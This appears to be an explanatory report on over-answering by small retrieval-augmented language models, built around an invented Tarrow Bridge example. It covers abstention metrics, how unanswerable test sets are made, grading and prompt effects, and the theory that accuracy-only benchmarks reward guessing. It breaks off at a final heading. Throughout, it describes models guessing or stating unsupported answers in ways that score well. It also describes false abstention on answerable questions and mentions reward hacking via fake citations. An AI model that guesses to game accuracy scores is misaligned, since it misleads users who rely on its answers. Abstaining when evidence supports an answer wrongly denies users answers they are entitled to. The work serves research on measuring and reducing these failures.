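# Why small instruction-tuned language models answer without sufficient evidence

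## What over-answering is, and why it matters for small models

Over-answering is a failure in which a language model answers a question even though the available evidence does not support an answer. A correct answer still counts as over-answering if nothing available to the model supported it. The alternative is abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it lacks evidence. Researchers study the problem mostly in question answering over documents, where a program searches a collection, passes a few extracts to the model and asks for an answer. Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, deserve separate attention because organisations that cannot or will not send their documents to a large model hosted elsewhere often choose small ones for this work.

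The Tarrow Bridge, invented for this example, opened in 1934. A search for the question "In what year did the Tarrow Bridge open to traffic?" could return four quite different sets of passages.

| Set of documents | Passages | What a careful reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | "The Tarrow Bridge opened to traffic in May 1934." | Answers 1934. |
| Gold passage plus distractors | The same sentence, with "Work on the Tarrow Bridge began in 1930" and "The Corran Bridge, downstream, opened in 1951." | Answers 1934 and ignores the other years. |
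| Distractors only | The sentences about 1930 and 1951, and nothing else. | Declines, perhaps adding that work began in 1930. |
| Misleading passage | "The Tarrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1943." | Answers 1943, or points out the conflict if they remember 1934. |

Over-answering is easiest to see when a model is given only the distractors. They contain the right bridge, the word "opened" and two years, so the model can easily answer 1930 or 1951, or reach 1933 by guessing how long the work took. The misleading passage causes a different problem, because anyone who answers 1943 has read it correctly and the passage itself is wrong.

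Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, build the first three of these situations from existing question sets. They supply the gold documents alone, mix in distractors, or replace every gold document with a distractor. The distractors come from near the top of a search ranking, so they resemble the documents a real search engine wrongly returns.

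### How a question reaches the model

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. The adjustable numbers it uses to do this are called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions on a huge body of text, and the parameters end up storing some information about much of what that text contained.

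After pretraining, a model continues text, which doesn't always mean answering. Given a question, it may produce five more, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers therefore train it further to follow requests, using requests paired with good responses and often people's ratings of competing responses. This further training is called instruction tuning.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes a model's input without changing its parameters. A search program compares the question with every passage in a collection, ranks them by shared words or by numerical representations of meaning, and keeps the top few. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the top five for one of its question sets, while Rajapakse and de Rijke supply between three and twenty documents. Another program then combines an instruction, the passages and the question into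 a single text, which the model uses to generate its answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke require the model to write out its reasoning first and then put the answer between tags, using the fixed string "NO-RES" to abstain.

If the collection contains nothing about the opening of the Tarrow Bridge, an ordinary search program still returns its highest-ranked passages, unless its designer has set a cut-off. Search therefore routinely returns sets made up entirely of distractors. Researchers label passages "gold" or "distractor" in their own files, but the model receives only the text, to which it may add whatever it can recall from training.

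### Terms

- *Gold passage*: a passage that a dataset marks as supporting the correct answer.
- *Distractor*: a retrieved passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer.
- *Misleading passage*: a passage that supports a wrong answer.
- *Abstention*: declining to answer because evidence is lacking. The wording can vary. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) accept "I don't know", an expression of high uncertainty, or an objection to the question itself. They exclude a direct answer without caveats.
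- *False abstention*: abstaining although the evidence supports an answer, as when a model with the 1934 sentence in its input replies that the passages do not settle the matter. Some papers call this over-abstention.
- *Parametric memory*: what a model can recall from training without any document.
- *Closed-book*: answering with no documents supplied.
- *Frozen model*: a model that researchers use as released, with no further training.
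- *Discrimination*: how well a model's choice to answer or abstain separates answerable from unanswerable cases.
- *Answering threshold*: how readily a model answers at a given level of evidence. A model with a low threshold answers on thin evidence.
- *Exact match*: a score that counts an answer as correct only if it equals a reference answer after normalisation, which usually means ignoring capitals and punctuation. "1934" passes; "in May 1934" fails.

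### What counts as sufficient evidence

Everything above depends on being able to say when evidence supports an answer. Joren and colleagues treat supplied text as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. Formally, the supplied text, or context C, is sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. To be plausible in this sense, A′ must be the kind of thing the question asks for, so a question about a birthplace needs a place.

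Joren and colleagues deliberately left the true answer out of this definition, because a system in use has no answer key to consult. As a result, even the false sentence about 1943 counts as sufficient evidence. This distinguishes a model that repeats a document's error from one that invents a year.

Text is insufficient when it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or when the question requires specialised knowledge that the text lacks. If the 1934 and 1943 sentences appear together with nothing to show which is right, the evidence is insufficient even though one of them is a gold passage.

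An answer can combine facts from the text, but it should not fill gaps with likely guesses. "Work began in 1930" and "the bridge opened four years after work began" together establish that the bridge opened in 1934, though neither does alone. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born.

It is harder to judge whether evidence is sufficient when the text is ambiguous. Joren and colleagues count "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the evidence becomes sufficient. Many sensible people would have answered "France" without that detail. Some of what a test records as over-answering therefore depends on how strict its labellers were, which may partly explain why two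 tests disagree. Even a gold passage can be insufficient evidence because, as Joren and colleagues point out, documents that datasets mark as gold vary in how much they reveal about the answer.

### Behaviour that resembles over-answering

Suppose the model has the sentence about May 1934 in its input and answers 1930. This is a reading error, because the model had sufficient evidence and still answered wrongly. Abstaining would also have been a mistake. Reading errors and over-answering are easy to confuse because many researchers call both "hallucination". Joren and colleagues sort responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations, and they can tell reading errors from over-answering only because they separate the cases with sufficient evidence from the rest.

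Suppose the model has only the distractors and answers 1934, because its training text included a history of the bridge. The documents do not support the answer, but the model's parametric memory does. Whether this is an error depends on what the task asked for. Rajapakse and de Rijke argue that in high-stakes fields a model must answer solely from the retrieved documents. This rule makes sense for a hospital asking about its current dosing protocol, for example, where a fact recalled from an old textbook could do harm. The answer 1934 is over-answering under this rule. Joren and colleagues instead describe an ideal model that combines the documents with its parametric knowledge and abstains, or asks for more information, only when the two together fall short. A reliably recalled 1934 is a good answer by that standard. It is unfair to score the recalled answer as a failure if the test prompt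 never states which rule applies.

A model that answers correctly on insufficient evidence may not have recalled the answer from memory. Joren and colleagues list other explanations. The model may have guessed, which gives it an even chance on a yes-or-no question and is about as easy when the question is which of two bands has more members. It may also have combined part of the answer from the documents with part from memory. One of their questions is about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and the role she played in a television series. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to supply those. Researchers often test for memory by asking the same question closed-book, without the documents. This catches facts the model can recall unaided, but it can miss cases like this one, where the model needs the document to know which actress to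 consider.

Refusing a harmful request is also different from abstaining for lack of evidence. A model that declines to explain how to build a bomb may have all the information it needs, but its developers have trained it to withhold the answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke, like many others, use "refusal" for what this report calls abstention. Testers measure the two separately. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in an article on the model MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, describes one test that rewards correct facts and penalises hallucinated ones, and a separate safety index for how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A good score on the safety index does not show that a model will abstain when it lacks evidence, as in the Tarrow Bridge example.

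### Why people use small models

Rajapakse and de Rijke give the usual reasons for using small models: they are cheap to train and run, and they suit organisations that can't use the largest commercial models because of computing budgets, privacy requirements or regulators. A law firm, for example, can keep its case files on its own machine if the model runs there too. RAG seems to suit small models because the documents can supply facts that a few billion parameters do not hold, but the model then depends heavily on what the search returns.

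Memory largely determines which models can run locally. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). By the same calculation, a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, reduces the memory needed. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* accepts any model for its phone tests that fits in 8 gigabytes after quantisation, including working memory for a moderately long input.

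Small models current in late 2026 include Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, Mistral's Ministral 3 (in 3 and 8 billion parameter versions), K2 Horizon 7B, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announced LFM3-1.7B in October. The model fits in about one gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter. It led the Artificial Analysis phone ranking at the end of November (Rozier, *L'IA sur smartphone*). Google released Gemma 4 E2B and E4B for phones in April (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*).

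The limit of 10 billion parameters is a convention, and other writers set it elsewhere. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of running models on local hardware, includes models with up to 20 billion *active* parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, for example, activates fewer than 3 billion of its 15 billion. The Qwen4 model in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) has 35 billion in total. Neither model is small if all its parameters are counted. Fitting on a phone no longer shows that a model is small either, because PrismML has compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to 3.9 gigabytes, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro.

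Most published tests of over-answering use models from 2024 and 2025, which are older than these releases. Rajapakse and de Rijke presented their paper in July 2026 with results for Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the newest of which came out in January 2025. LFM3-1.7B may behave differently. The word "smaller" can also mislead, because Joren and colleagues apply it to Gemma 2, which they tested in a version with 27 billion parameters.

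### Two questions about small models

It is hard to tell whether small models over-answer more than large ones, partly because large models recall more facts. Given the same distractors, a large model may correctly answer 1934 from memory while a small one answers 1951. A test that scores only correctness will then make the large model look more careful than it is, even though the passages did not support its answer. Developers also tune their models differently, so a gap between a small model from one company and a large model from another may have little to do with size. The most informative comparisons keep the model family, the passages and the instruction the same.

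Small models may over-answer because they are too willing to answer or because they can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Imagine two models, each given 100 questions of each kind. The first answers 98 of the answerable questions and 60 of the unanswerable ones. When told to be careful, it answers 93 and 12. It could already distinguish the two kinds well, but its threshold for answering was too low, so changing the instruction removed most of its unsupported answers. The second model answers 75 and 70, then 40 and 36 after the same warning. It over-answers about half as often as before, but because it distinguishes the two kinds so poorly, it loses 35 legitimate answers while avoiding 34 unsupported ones. A test that used only unanswerable questions would show an improvement in both models.

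Small models could be too willing to answer, poor at judging whether the evidence is sufficient, or both. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also tend to abstain when the documents contain the answer. If so, excess willingness cannot be the whole explanation. The distinction matters because a reworded prompt or a heavier penalty for wrong answers can change how readily a model answers, but poor judgment of the evidence calls for a model that reads it better or a separate check before the model answers.

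## How over-answering is measured

Researchers test a model on answerable and unanswerable questions and measure how often it answers each kind. They need at least these two rates to distinguish a model that is too willing to answer from one that judges evidence poorly. Most measures combine the two rates, and some also include the correctness of the answers or the model's reported confidence.

### The basic rates

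Two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. Model A answers 90 of the answerable questions and 75 of the unanswerable ones. Model B answers 50 and 27, respectively. For each model, four-fifths of the answers to answerable questions are correct, and every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
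| Over-answer rate | answers to unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable questions | 75% | 27% |
| False-abstention rate | abstentions on answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions | 10% | 50% |
| Coverage | all answers ÷ all questions | 165 ÷ 200 = 82.5% | 77 ÷ 200 = 38.5% |
| Accuracy among answered | correct answers ÷ all answers | 72 ÷ 165 = 44% | 40 ÷ 77 = 52% |

Judged by the over-answer rate alone, model B looks much more careful than model A. Coverage and accuracy among answered questions also depend on the test's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If the test had 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, model A's accuracy among answered questions would rise from 44% to 73% without any change in its behavior.

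Measures with similar names sometimes use different denominators. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, counts false abstentions only on questions that the model answers correctly when given gold passages and a particular reference prompt. This avoids penalising a model for declining a question it would have got wrong. It also makes the false-abstention rate under the reference prompt zero by definition, although the models answered only 79% of all questions with that prompt and gold passages.

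*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures from document search. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, or one minus the over-answer rate. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Model A has a recall of 25%, a precision of 71% and an F1 of 0.37, while model B has a recall of 73%, a precision of 59% and an F1 of 0.65.

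### Separating discrimination from threshold

B beats A comfortably on F1, yet a single model could produce both sets of figures if someone moved its answering threshold. Signal detection theory makes this precise. It supposes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence for answering, and that the model answers whenever the amount exceeds a fixed bar. Answerable questions give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap, so wherever the bar stands the model will usually make some errors of both kinds. The usual version assumes that the amounts follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures discrimination and goes by the name d′ ("d-prime"):

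d′ = z(answer rate on answerable questions) − z(answer rate on unanswerable questions)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. The conversion is needed because the same change in percentage corresponds to a larger shift near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 55% takes a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, while going from 90% to 95% takes 0.36.

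For the two models:

- Model A: z(90%) − z(75%) = 1.28 − 0.67 = 0.61
- Model B: z(50%) − z(27%) = 0 − (−0.61) = 0.61

Models A and B are equally good at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, though neither does so very well. Subtracting each model's answer rate on unanswerable questions from its rate on answerable ones would have given 15 points for A and 23 for B, wrongly suggesting that B discriminates better. If the unanswerable curve is centred on 0 and the answerable curve on 0.61, model A's bar for answering is at −0.67, so it answers even when it has somewhat less evidence than a typical unanswerable question provides. Model B's bar is at 0.61, so it declines half of the answerable questions.

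*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the companion formula for the threshold, or criterion: c = −½ × [z(answer rate on answerable questions) + z(answer rate on unanswerable questions)]. A positive c means reluctance to answer. Model A scores −0.98 and model B +0.31. *AgentAbstain* (2026) instead treats abstaining as the response to be detected, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive value means eagerness to act.

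Real models show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues compared how two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, decide whether to call a software tool. Their average accuracies across the two kinds of case were nearly identical, at 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a wider spread among eight large models on multiple-choice questions, with abstention rates from 0% to 63% when the correct option was present. Replacing that option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

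With 100 questions of each kind, sampling error alone makes each d′ in the example uncertain by about ±0.4, so a real comparison needs more questions. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, a 2026 study of refusals of harmful requests, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101 and z becomes −2.58. d′ does not measure whether the answers are correct, and it rises if the tester picks unanswerable questions that are easier to spot. Dong and colleagues also warn that c depends on each benchmark's mix of examples.

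### Measures that use confidence

A model can attach a confidence to each reply, either by stating a number or through the probabilities it gives to possible words. A developer could then accept only the replies above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off accepts more replies, which raises coverage, and usually lets in more errors. The risk-coverage curve plots the share of accepted replies that are wrong against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) averages that share over every possible cut-off:

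AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the k most confident replies ÷ k), summed over k = 1 to n

Suppose a model gives four answers and only the third most confident is wrong. The share of errors among its one, two, three and four most confident answers is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. The average, 0.15, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. If the most confident answer had been the wrong one instead, the AURC would have been 0.52, although accuracy is 75% in both cases. Setiawan includes abstentions in the ranking and counts them as correct on questions the model should decline, so AURC figures from different papers may not be comparable.

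Expected calibration error (ECE) asks instead whether the stated numbers are accurate. The tester sorts replies into bands by confidence and compares the share correct in each band with the confidence stated there:

ECE = Σ (replies in band ÷ all replies) × |share correct in band − confidence of band|

If half of a model's replies have a confidence between 90% and 100%, and 60% of them are correct, the gap from the middle of the band is 35 percentage points. If the other half have a confidence between 70% and 80%, and 65% are correct, the gap is 10 points. Each band holds half the replies, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.225. Some researchers measure the gap from the average confidence within each band instead of the middle.

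A model can become better calibrated while losing the ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence more accurately. In two of three runs, the trained model stated the same confidence, 29%, for about 99% of its answers. This brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but no confidence cut-off could separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

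### Flip accuracy

All these measures pool results across questions. Flip accuracy follows a single question as the evidence grows, and checks whether the model starts answering exactly when the evidence first suffices. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, build four versions of the supplied text for each question. For the Tarrow Bridge they might be:

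1. A passage about the river, which does not help.
2. "Work on the Tarrow Bridge began in 1930", which is part of what a reader needs.
3. The same sentence with "The bridge opened four years after work began", which is just enough.
4. Both sentences with a further report of the 1934 opening, which is more than enough.

For each version, Sato and colleagues subtract the log probability of the abstention marker from the log probability of the start of the correct answer. A positive result means that the model favours answering. Then:

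flip accuracy = questions whose first positive score comes at version 3 ÷ all questions

They also report how often the model abstains on versions 1 and 2 (pre-boundary abstention), how often it favours the answer on version 3 (boundary activation), and whether it still does so on version 4. A model they trained only on answerable examples scored 1.000 on boundary activation but 0 on flip accuracy, because it was already answering before the evidence sufficed. The score compares abstention only with the correct answer, so it could miss a model that prefers a wrong answer on version 2.

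### How researchers make questions unanswerable

All these measures rely on labels for which questions are unanswerable, and the labels are less reliable than the formulas. For SQuAD 2.0, described in *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write questions that a given paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be about things the paragraph mentioned, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which made the Act the tempting wrong answer. About half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, from both people and programs, matched the tempting answers.

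The workers produced 53,775 questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that 7 were answerable. A system that always abstained scored 48.9 out of 100 on the test set, because that was the share of unanswerable questions. The best program at the time scored 66.3, only 17.4 points higher. The method is also weak for studying retrieval, because the workers changed the question while keeping the paragraph, so the test can't measure how a model would treat the same question with better evidence. Unlike most people who type a question into a search box, the workers had also just read the paragraph that fails to answer it.

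Retrieval is an easier source of unanswerable questions, since a search often returns passages without the answer. Two benchmarks from 2024 made this a standard test. Setiawan describes RGB as mixing related distractors into the passages in graded proportions and including a test of "negative rejection", where the model should decline to answer. NoMIRACL covers 18 languages and treats a question as unanswerable if human annotators judged every passage they saw irrelevant. Passages gathered this way can be too easy to reject. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite an earlier collection in which 65% of the unanswerable examples contained no plausible answer. Some questions may also be answerable after all, because a passage can give the answer in different words.

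A tester can delete the gold passages to ask the same question with and without its evidence, but other passages may still contain the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, measured how often they do in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They started with 748 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, that the full collection could answer. After they removed the gold articles, the answer's text still appeared in the 50 best remaining passages for 66% of the questions, leaving 257 without it. The same was true for 52% of 1,634 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts, leaving 783. Some of these matches were probably coincidental mentions that did not support the answer, so excluding every question with a match may have discarded good test cases.

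Chandradevan and colleagues also excluded answers that were years, other numbers, or yes or no, which would have ruled out the Tarrow Bridge question. They did so partly because such answers may still be recoverable from the text after deletion. A text search cannot catch an answer that a reader has to infer, such as an opening year calculated from the start date and length of construction.

Programmed edits give the tester more control. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rewrite answerable cases with 176 recipes, for example by introducing an ambiguity or a contradiction, and keeps only the edits that every checking model approves. A human expert approved 93.1% of a sample from one of the resulting sets and 88.3% from the other. Setiawan's program replaces the correct answer in a gold passage with a wrong one of the same type. An audit of 200 such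 edits classed 13% as broken and another 28% as awkward or containing leftover clues. In one edit, the program replaced the coach Don Shula with "Linda Warren", but the next sentence still began "Shula retired", so a model could still infer the original answer from the text.

Setiawan counts any answer to a misleadingly edited passage as a failure, even if the answer is true. But a false passage can still be sufficient evidence in Joren and colleagues' sense, so the answer rate on these passages should not be averaged with the rate on passages that give insufficient evidence.

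### How scoring changes the result

Measuring over-answering requires separating answers from abstentions and correct answers from wrong ones. Exact match does both badly when replies are long. Extra words make a correct answer fail, so a verbose model scores lower without being less accurate. Chandradevan and colleagues accept any answer that contains the reference text, but their audit found that this scoring still missed some correct answers, so they treat their wrong-answer rates as upper bounds. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, a 2025 paper on training models to abstain, also points out that checking for the literal word "Abstain" is unfair to a model that has not been taught to use it and writes "more information is needed" instead.

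A longer list of phrases helps only partly. Moon compared two automatic graders with checked labels on 240 replies. One looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence and reference answers in the text, and it agreed with 83.8% of the labels. The other, a language model acting as judge, agreed with 97.1%. The model judge classed about 20% of replies to one prompt as abstentions, but more than a third of these had no abstention phrase in the first sentence. For three of the four model families, nearly every abstention lacked such a phrase, so the phrase list would have missed almost all of them. Phrase lists work better when the prompt dictates the wording. Chandradevan and colleagues required most of their models to end with "Final answer: unknown" if they could not answer, and found their abstention labels reliable.

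Model judges make mistakes too. The judge in *AbstentionBench*, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Suppose a judge mislabels 12% of replies at random in both directions. Model A's measured answer rates would fall from 90% to 80% and from 75% to 69%. Model B's 50% rate would stay the same, and its 27% rate would rise to 33%. Both models have a true d′ of 0.61, but the measured values would be 0.36 for A and 0.45 for B, so grading errors alone would make two equal models look different.

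Many replies warn that the passages are inconclusive and then offer a guess. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstentions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, records separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer. After the researchers altered the internal activations of a Qwen 3.5 model to make it abstain, the model abstained in 88% of cases, but in 60% of cases it also attempted an answer. The change therefore worked in 88% of cases if these mixed replies count as abstentions, but in only 28% if the model had to decline outright.

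Evaluations also need a rule for unusable output. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, also from 2026, scores only the questions on which every method it compares produced a usable reply. This keeps formatting failures out of the comparison, but the scores then don't show how often a model produces gibberish, which a developer would want to know if it happened on a tenth of questions.

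### How the prompt changes the result

Abstention can depend more on whether the prompt explicitly offers "I abstain" as a reply than on the confidence threshold it sets. Moon tested twelve training stages of four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions without documents. When the prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With no scoring rule, the same line raised it from 4% to 54%. When the line was included, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

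Among the four finished models without a scoring rule, OLMo 2 abstained least when the prompt did not mention abstaining (1%) and most when the line was added (81%). The line both names the option of abstaining and restricts the reply, so Moon can't tell which had more effect. But a request for brevity alone lowered abstention and permission to abstain alone raised it, which suggests that naming the option matters. The questions had known answers, so the experiment doesn't measure over-answering from documents, but it does show that abstention rates depend on the prompt as well as the model.

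A required "answer or abstain" field is a stronger version of the same cue. Setiawan requires every reply to begin with a field containing one of those two words. This makes abstentions easy to count, but even the baseline prompt, which doesn't say when to abstain, presents abstaining as one of two options. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B answered none of 202 Natural Questions items when the passages lacked the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues let Qwen3-8B run its own searches and write freely before a final line. After they removed the evidence, it abstained on only 15% of 257 Natural Questions items. The models, passages and search methods all differ, so the field may explain only part of the gap. Neither number is a safe estimate of how a small Qwen model would behave in a product.

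## Theoretical reasons why training favours answering over abstaining

Developers train a language model first to imitate text and then to give good answers, and either stage can reward an answer that the model has no basis for. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. It keeps the central theorem and adds experiments on grading.

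By "hallucination" they mean a plausible falsehood. Unlike over-answering, this includes misreadings of a good passage and leaves out lucky guesses.

### Why imitating text produces errors

Pretraining text has no labels showing which statements are true. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if every statement in the text were true, a model fitted to it would tend to produce falsehoods. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one.

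They divide all plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the distribution of training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model counts as judging the text valid. The theorem is:

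error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's output that is false. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

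The factor of 2 follows from the two ways the model can misjudge a text. If it judges a false text valid, it must produce that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so its probability in the model's output is more than twice its share of the test. If the model judges valid texts invalid, the argument relies on calibration. Those texts have some total probability in the training text, and a calibrated model gives about the same total to everything it judges invalid. Each valid text gets at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for little of this total and errors make up the rest.

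Suppose that 100 opening years are plausible for the Tarrow Bridge and that the model's training sample did not state which is correct. Suppose also that people who write about such questions give the correct year 80% of the time and admit ignorance 20% of the time. Two models that know nothing about the bridge could behave as follows.

| | Imitates the 80/20 split | Always replies "I don't know" |
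|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I don't know" | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability of each year | 0.008 | 0 |
| Is-It-Valid error rate | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| δ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 0.78 | below 0 |
| Actual error rate | 0.79 | 0 |

Both models classify "I don't know" as valid and every year as invalid, including the right year. The right year makes up 40% of the test. The imitator is calibrated in the theorem's sense and wrong 79% of the time. The abstainer is never wrong, but it gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, compared with 0.2 in the training text. Pretraining favours the imitator because, as Kalai and colleagues show, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the training loss whenever δ is above zero.

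The example also shows why adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training text is not enough. These admissions reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which differ from the model's. A model can learn how often people say "I don't know" without learning which questions it should answer that way.

In theory, for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts δ, a small allowance for the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum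 error rate falls from 20% to about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

None of this makes over-answering inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. The theorem explains why a pretrained model fills gaps with likely-looking answers, but not why instruction tuning fails to stop this.

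### What accuracy scores reward

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If the tester also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining is better.

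The general rule follows from the same sum. If an answer has a chance p of being right and an error costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives:

L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer, t | Penalty for an error, L | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence |
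|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 |

The 2025 version of the paper gives the wrong penalty for 75% (2), which the *Nature* version corrects. A tester can create the same incentive without penalties by awarding t points for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit. They argue that developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, which favours models that guess. OpenAI's post announcing their paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini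 is therefore two points ahead on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

The *Nature* paper includes an experiment on how this could discourage a developer from reducing errors. Kalai and colleagues had four large models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced accuracy for all four. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 0.71 to 0.61, although its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the method.

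Search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues observe that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when search finds nothing conclusive. A model given only the Tarrow distractors might estimate that a bridge takes about four years to build, add four to 1930, and score a point.

The result assumes that the grader marks every abstention wrong. That is true of ordinary question sets, in which every question has an answer, but SQuAD 2.0 and similar tests give credit for abstaining on their unanswerable questions. On those tests, a model scores best by abstaining whenever the question is more likely to be unanswerable than its best guess is to be right. The incentive to guess therefore depends on how much a developer cares about document tests with unanswerable questions relative to ordinary question sets.

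*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the grading argument. It maintains that a model cannot be rewarded for guessing instead of abstaining, because it never chooses between them and only computes the next token. This objection seems weaker than it first appears. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and the grading argument only requires that training can make that sequence more or less probable.

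The theory shows that accuracy scores favour answering over abstaining, but it doesn't establish how much that incentive matters, either in general or for a particular small model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically.

### Training on answers the model could not have known

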